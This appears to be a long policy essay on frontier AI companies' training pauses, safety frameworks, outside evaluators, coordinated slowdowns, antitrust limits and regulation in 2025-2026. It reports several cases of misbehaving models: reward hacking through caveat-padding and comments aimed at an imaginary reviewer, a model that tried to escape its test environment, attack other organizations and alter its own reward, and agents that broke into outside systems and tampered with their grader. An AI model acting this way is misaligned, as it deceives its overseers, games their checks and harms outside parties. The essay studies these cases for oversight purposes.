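Anthropic has also interrupted parts of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks in simulated environments and receives a reward for success. A model may learn to earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

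In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing comments to an imaginary reviewer. The model had also learned to score better on honesty by adding many caveats. Anthropic returned to a version saved three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026).

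By spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it used for its production models, and found faults in more than 10 percent of those environments. Some of its human reviewers had dismissed real problems as false alarms.

Anthropic showed why such faults matter by deliberately training a model in 80 environments where reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In later simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment, attack other organizations' infrastructure and alter its own reward, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). The same model before this training, and models already on sale, did not behave in comparably dangerous ways. The freeze was therefore useful for safety, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would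 sacrifice its competitive position. Faulty environments also produce worse models, so even a company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to fix them.

The pauses that followed the agent incidents of summer 2026 are closer to what advocates of stopping have in mind. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of this training, though some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Mills and Sabin wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

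Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features for a time. The wages were a minor expense. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and spent six months on this work, the total would be $75 million, or about eight hours of revenue at Anthropic's October rate. The company probably lost more by postponing the features, but outsiders cannot easily estimate how much.

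The main cases differ in what the company held back and what it continued:

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019)** | The full model | Nine months | Research on larger models |
| **ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2025)** | Answers to some weapons-related requests | Since May 2025 | Release and further training |
| **Mythos (Anthropic, 2026)** | General access | About four months | Internal use and training of successors |
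| **Training pause (OpenAI, 2026)** | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Other development |
| **Training pause (Anthropic, 2026)** | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Other development |

Amodei listed other sacrifices in his reply to Calvin. He said Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they buy through a third country, and that it supported California's AI law when regulation was unpopular. Calvin's list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its team designing its own chips, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business decisions made before the call for pacing.

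Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic has given up revenue for safety while buying the means to go faster, as one would expect of a company that thinks it must lead in order to influence others. Its sacrifices are good evidence that it cares about more than profit, but only weak evidence that it would give up the lead.

### Rushed tests and late reports

OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, according to the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it "failed" its first test* (2024). One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

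The following spring, some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3 model, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of its testers said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation is a reasonable explanation for some of the change, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it does not shorten a trial in which volunteers do weeks of laboratory work.

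Companies have also released models before telling the public how they had tested them:

- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. It told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and so did not need one.
- **Google** made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first, short safety report about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge, according to Time magazine. Google said it was keeping its commitments.
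- **xAI** released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report on it in August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said in the meantime that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results.

xAI had also missed a deadline that it had set for itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May that the date had passed, and the finished framework appeared in August. Anthropic has admitted smaller lapses, including a round of tests in 2024 that it completed three days late.

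Google's defense shows how a company can satisfy the wording of a promise while defeating its purpose. A model that millions of people can use poses the same risk of misuse whether its developer calls it experimental or finished. OpenAI's defense of GPT-4.1 is stronger, because a model less capable than those already on sale probably adds little danger. But both companies decided for themselves whether their promises applied.

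None of these models is known to have caused a catastrophe, so the companies may have judged the risks correctly. But the cases are evidence of the companies' priorities. When a launch date and a safety report conflicted, the report came late, even though finishing it first would have delayed the launch by only a few weeks. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

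### What the scorecards measure

Individual cases may not be representative, because journalists look for failures and companies publicize their sacrifices. Several groups have instead assessed many companies against the same criteria.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release and to protect the models' weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

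A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of security, not that the company had none. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses in detail, but it could still publish an outside auditor's verdict on them. Without something like that, outsiders can't tell whether the company is careless about security or just keeping its defenses private.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. A month after that deadline, METR counted 12 published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practices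 from all 12 would have scored 52 percent.

The Seoul companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This is much closer to a commitment to stop, but much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides when a model has reached them. Anthropic's current policy, which lets it continue without the safeguards it recommends, is hard to reconcile with that promise.

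The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received a D or D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

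A high score on these measures shows that a company discloses more and has adopted more of the practices that experts recommend. Disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes, and they have no reason to trust a company that publishes nothing. But a company can earn many of the points without giving up much, for instance by publishing a report or opening a channel for whistleblowers. The scores don't show what it would do if a safety measure meant losing the lead.

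A high score also doesn't guarantee that a company controls its models. OpenAI came first in the White House study and tied for the best letter grade in the December index. Seven months later, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. The scores still have some value, because companies with lower grades may have had similar incidents without detecting or reporting them.

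### Why a low risk is not proof of caution

An outside reviewer with access to a company's internal evidence can ask whether its models are safe, and why. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

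The August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the new estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and its success in training models to behave well.

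Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's explanation matters more than its agreement with the estimate. A laboratory that has had no accidents with a virus because its containment works can probably handle a somewhat more dangerous one, but if the virus was harmless, the clean record is no evidence that it can. METR's judgment puts Anthropic closer to the laboratory with the harmless virus. Anthropic was still training more capable models, which was steadily removing the main reason the risk was low.

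Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had wider access for its separate study of automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that the risk from the July models was low.

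According to Mother Jones, Anthropic now plans to give six METR staff employee-like access, but critics doubt that METR can be a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The October review is some evidence against the strongest form of that criticism, since Anthropic let an unflattering assessment appear. But it does not show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to continue training, because that conclusion would hurt Anthropic far more than an unflattering review.

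### Whether any company has stopped under its framework

No frontier developer has publicly reported stopping training because a model reached a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework. The pauses of summer 2026 came after agents had broken into real systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

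Adler's distinction matters because a threshold is supposed to trigger a pause before anything has gone wrong, when the evidence is less clear. An incident is clearer evidence of a problem, and it makes a pause easier to defend to investors and customers. The pauses show that companies can interrupt training without collapsing, even while they prepare to sell shares to the public, but not that a company would do so because of a test result, or for long enough to lose its place in the race.

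Companies have not stopped, but that does not prove they would refuse to. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy gave it no reason to pause because it had the required safeguards ready. The threshold for automated research might have been a harder test of whether it would pause, but Anthropic dropped its promise to do so nine months before it told investors that it had met that threshold.

In a decisive test of a safety framework, a company would have written down the threshold and the duty to stop well in advance, and its model would reach that threshold while the safeguards were still missing and a close rival was still training. If the company then halted both training and research use of the model for months, and let outsiders confirm it, that would be strong evidence that a framework can restrain a company under competitive pressure. If it continued, or changed the rule after the model reached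 the threshold, the framework would have failed.

Anthropic's new rule against using a frontier model for capability research in its first 14 days is a much smaller test. The rule will be hardest to keep if a rival has just overtaken Anthropic and the new model is Anthropic's best chance of catching up.

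## Agreements among companies to slow down together

Anthropic could keep its 14-day rule more easily if OpenAI and Google adopted the same one. Several developers have said they would even slow down or stop if their rivals did too. Such an agreement would work only if each company could tell whether the others were keeping it, and if American law allowed them to make it.

### Early proposals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). It was worried about a race late in the development of AGI. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

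OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI, and to assist it instead. Keeping this promise would remove a competitor when competition is most dangerous. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted its caution, and companies that each think themselves the most careful will never find a rival to assist. The promise also doesn't apply when the leader is reckless, which is when a race most needs to stop.

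Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out a fuller scheme in 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
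3. The developer, or an outside body, notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it more closely against theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume the work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

Under an ordinary safety framework, a company that finds a danger and pauses falls behind rivals that never looked for one. The joint scheme reduces this disadvantage of honest testing because the rivals pause too, but it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. A leader about to release a profitable model would lose more from a pause than the others, so it has a reason to test less rigorously. A company that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, because the leader would then have to wait. One version of the scheme addresses both problems by having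 a single auditor test every company's models.

Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a model has to be to fail an evaluation, and how similar another model has to be for its developer to pause too. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which is easy to agree on while "sufficiently" is undefined.

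### From a preference to a plan

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was because each company doubted that the others would follow. That is probably only part of the reason, since Amodei, for one, saw little use in a pause at the time.

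By 2026 some company leaders openly described the preferences of the assurance game. In January Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said they would prefer a mutual slowdown. According to Felstead, Anthropic later wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

The agent incidents that summer made the question more urgent. About 1,200 agents took part in the July escape at OpenAI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused some training and work on its next model, Astra. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside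 systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

In his September essay, Amodei asked every frontier developer to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test. It also objects that Amodei never explains how he gets from this incident to his forecast that agents might soon take over the internet. The second objection is fair, because the forecast depends on how fast capabilities grow and he shows no calculation. The first is weaker, because the missing safeguards help explain why the agents were willing to attack computers at all, but not why they attacked a company outside the test.

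Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, China above all, and work out how to verify it.

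The second step would make companies slow down together. Holland & Knight explain that it might use checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into software on its own would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer could continue. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that some of this would need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions. He thinks regulation would work best, because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

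### What the other chief executives endorsed

The leaders of three rival developers praised the essay within nine hours of its publication on September 12, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but they did not all agree to the same thing.

Sam Altman went furthest. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that he agreed the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a listing is a bigger sacrifice than posting a message, but it doesn't slow the training of any model.

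Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. He connected it with his July proposal for an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Such reviews might catch a dangerous product, but they come after the developer has trained the model and perhaps used it in research.

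The three endorsed slowing down in general, and Altman also endorsed a specific practice. Berkowitz wrote that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not one of the three, and nobody in China was changing position in a similar way.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Dario Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for the companies. The two-page document describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

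| Layer | Who does it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The company's technical staff | Monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems |
| **2** | An internal oversight team | Check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| **3** | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the same controls |
| **4** | An independent committee of the board | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them |

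The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to IANS, the text does not rule out a later law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

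The Accord could still do some good, because Meta and xAI, which did poorly in the 2025 safety index, have promised to let an outsider check their controls. But it sets no limit on speed, so a company with excellent controls could still develop its models as fast as it can. The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals may not learn from an audit whether the company has slowed down. Trump also gave the companies a reason not to slow down. He said at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place.

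### What embedded evaluators can see and do

An agreement to slow down needs someone who can see what a company does with models it hasn't released. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and access to internal tools much like that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details when they really matter.

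METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the deleted information. This is an improvement on the October review of the misalignment report, because Anthropic could have vetoed that review.

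As Anthropic has described the arrangement, METR has no power to stop a training run or a release. It can only tell people what it finds, and unlike bank supervisors, it has no fines to back up its findings. A critical METR report would matter only if customers, employees, rivals or lawmakers responded to it.

Another weakness is the small number of evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He argues that they would receive internal reports, training run records and test results faster than they could read them, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. Six people probably could not find every hidden fault, but they might be enough for a narrower task, such as confirming that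 a particular training run has stopped, if they know where to look.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, puts Anthropic's payments to another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, at $1 billion over five years. Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

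A dispute over publication complicated OpenAI's promise. Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible as its talks continued. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication of assessments, and to be open about what evaluators could not see. Those terms would also be a good test of OpenAI's arrangement.

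### Which agreements antitrust law allows

Even companies that trusted one another might not be legally free to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices or limit output. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing products closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

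Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. Felstead cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any deal. But a company that lost would owe three times the damage, or $15 billion if a court found that a pause had cost customers $5 billion.

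The risk depends on how the companies cooperate. The assessments below follow Felstead and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, and the last column covers the effect on the race.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Would it slow the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company sets its own pace | Low, because there is no agreement | Only if rivals choose to follow |
| Companies share technical information about threats, incidents and defenses | Low, if they leave out commercial plans | Not directly |
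| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses for all | Uncertain | Yes, if the auditor's tests are good |
| Companies agree directly to pause or to limit their speed | High | Yes, if they keep their word |
| A law requires every company to stop at a threshold | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Yes, if the government enforces it |

The law hinders the agreements that would do most to slow the race. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause work, but would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

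Uncertainty about antitrust law may also discourage milder cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already available to the public. ICLE, a research center for law and economics, cites an argument that antitrust concerns may hinder joint tests of unreleased models. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide those models from competitors.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who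 led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, argues that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work in the first place.

Kanter's answer is convincing for shared warnings and joint tests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But neither point settles whether companies may agree on how fast to develop their models. It is reasonable to suspect a cartel here, because leading companies that agreed to slow down could also use the agreement to protect their profits. An antitrust exemption could reduce that danger by covering only pauses triggered by an outside test and by expiring after a fixed period.

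The government could give companies several kinds of permission, some stronger than others. Officials withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of Biden's term and opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). New guidelines could explain when a pause would get the more lenient test. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The department relaunched these letters in July 2026, then withdrew one from 1987 the next month, as Lent and Schwartz (2026) discuss in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*.

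Neither guidelines nor letters would stop customers or state governments from suing. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) already mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress. Only Congress could remove most of the legal risk, by granting an exemption or by requiring the stop itself.

One lawful option in the meantime is for each company to set its own pace, publish evidence that it is keeping to it, and watch what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can sometimes stop without a contract if each sees soon enough that the others have stopped. But a company that has promised nothing can speed up again whenever it likes, and a plaintiff might cite public statements such as "we will slow down if they do" as evidence of a secret agreement.

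### How outsiders could tell that companies had slowed

Release dates are a poor guide to whether a company has slowed down. If a company holds back every new model for three extra months, there is one long gap between releases, and then its models appear as often as before. Its researchers can use each model during the wait, as Anthropic's staff did with the successors to Mythos.

The computing power that a company devotes to making models more capable is a better measure, but the total amount matters as well as its share of the company's computing power. If a company halves that share while its computing power doubles, it does as much of this work as before. Better methods can also produce more progress on the same chips, so an evaluator would have to track the results of internal tests too.

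An outsider would also need to know how fast the company would have moved without the slowdown. Amodei warns that progress "will still seem fast" under his plan. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, as METR estimated, the company could slow down by a quarter and still advance one and a half times as fast as in earlier years. So the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 eight weeks after the September essay doesn't show whether Anthropic had slowed down.

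Good evidence of a joint slowdown would start with a limit the companies published in advance, along with the conditions for lifting it and the name of whoever decides. Evaluators at every leading developer would then have to confirm each month how much computing power went into capability research and how staff were using unreleased models. If one major developer refused, the others could not be sure that the race had slowed.

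Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and antitrust lawyers would tell rivals not to exchange them. A single auditor for all the companies could collect the figures in confidence and publish only whether each company had stayed within its limit. The White House Accord instead left each company to find its own auditor.

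## Whether law can set and enforce a stopping point

A law could give every developer the same auditor and the same limit without raising an antitrust problem. It could also end the prisoner's dilemma by making racing a net loss for a company. Such a law needs a trigger that companies can recognize in advance and an official with the power to act on it. Congress has not passed one, though several states and the European Union have passed milder laws. In June 2026, without any new statute, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

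### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework, report serious safety incidents to the state and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

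SB 53 does not name any capability at which a company must stop. If a company's framework promises a pause at one of its own thresholds, carrying on would break the law, but the company can change the framework first. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

A company can also dispute what its framework means. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI, which had written the framework, answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

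SB 53 still has some value. A company that ignores its safety framework now risks a lawsuit, and one that weakens its framework must publicly explain why. The law makes broken commitments easier to notice, but it doesn't add much to what a company pays for breaking them.

New York's legislature tried to go further with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. As passed in June 2025, the act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026)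 reports that Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest among the laws in force to imposing a duty to stop. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties for such models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported that in May 2026 European negotiators postponed other parts of the act but kept the scrutiny of the most powerful models.

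Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. A signatory promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must show them to the Commission. The Commission can test the model, demand stronger safeguards, and make the company restrict or withdraw it. European regulators, unlike California's, can therefore overrule a company's judgment. But the act mainly reaches models on the European market, so a company could keep a troublesome model out of Europe and continue using it at home.

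The largest fines look small compared with the revenue of a frontier developer. The last column shows how long Anthropic would take to earn each amount at its October 2026 revenue rate of $81 billion a year.

| Law | Largest fine | Anthropic's earning time |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (California)** | $1 million per violation | 6 to 7 minutes |
| **RAISE Act (New York, from 2027)** | $3 million for a repeat violation | About 20 minutes |
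| **AI Act (European Union)** | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |

The American fines would be tiny compared with the $20 billion that the hypothetical company gained by skipping some months of tests. If the company had Anthropic's revenue, the European fine would be about $2.4 billion, leaving it with a gain of more than $17 billion. If regulators caught only half of all violations, a fine would have to exceed $40 billion to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. An order to withdraw the model is a more serious threat, because it takes away the sales that made skipping the tests worthwhile.

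### Approval before release

A government can also require developers to let it test a model before public release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary version, in which the developer of a "covered frontier model" gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

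The National Security Agency sets the threshold with a classified test of a model's hacking ability, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains. A company therefore cannot tell on its own whether its model is about to cross the threshold. A model that could help design a pathogen that causes a new pandemic might not meet the threshold if it were bad at hacking. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

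Ten days after the order, the administration took a much harsher step when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic halted access to both models on June 12 and restored it on July 1, after the department lifted the restrictions (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations that officials had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

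*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, also called the result a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has just watched a rival's best products disappear for 19 days is unlikely to refuse a nominally voluntary request from the same government, and OpenAI did not refuse.

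It is an odd kind of license, though, because nobody outside the government knows its requirements. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action arbitrary. The action apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, and officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, so outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to the company.

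The government has a testing agency in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Paul Christiano, who made the case for regulation in 2023, is its head of AI safety. Yet CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The decision came out of a contest among people with access to the president, including David Sacks. No company or federal department is legally required to listen to CAISI. Its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

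These weaknesses would matter even under a better law. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported that OpenAI called in June for mandatory CAISI tests before the most powerful models are released. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that such a requirement is effective only to the extent that the agency can keep up with every release. Because there are only about five frontier developers, it adds, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

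The order's legal basis is also weak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have imposed mandatory licensing without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. If courts treat software or its output as speech, even a statute would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. Senators Josh Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a statutory version in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to submit it to the Energy Department before selling it, or pay daily fines.

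The events of June are good evidence that a government can stop the sale of a frontier model almost overnight, but no evidence that it can stop development. Although export controls kept customers from using Fable 5, Anthropic had trained two successors to Mythos 5 by mid-July.

### Red lines

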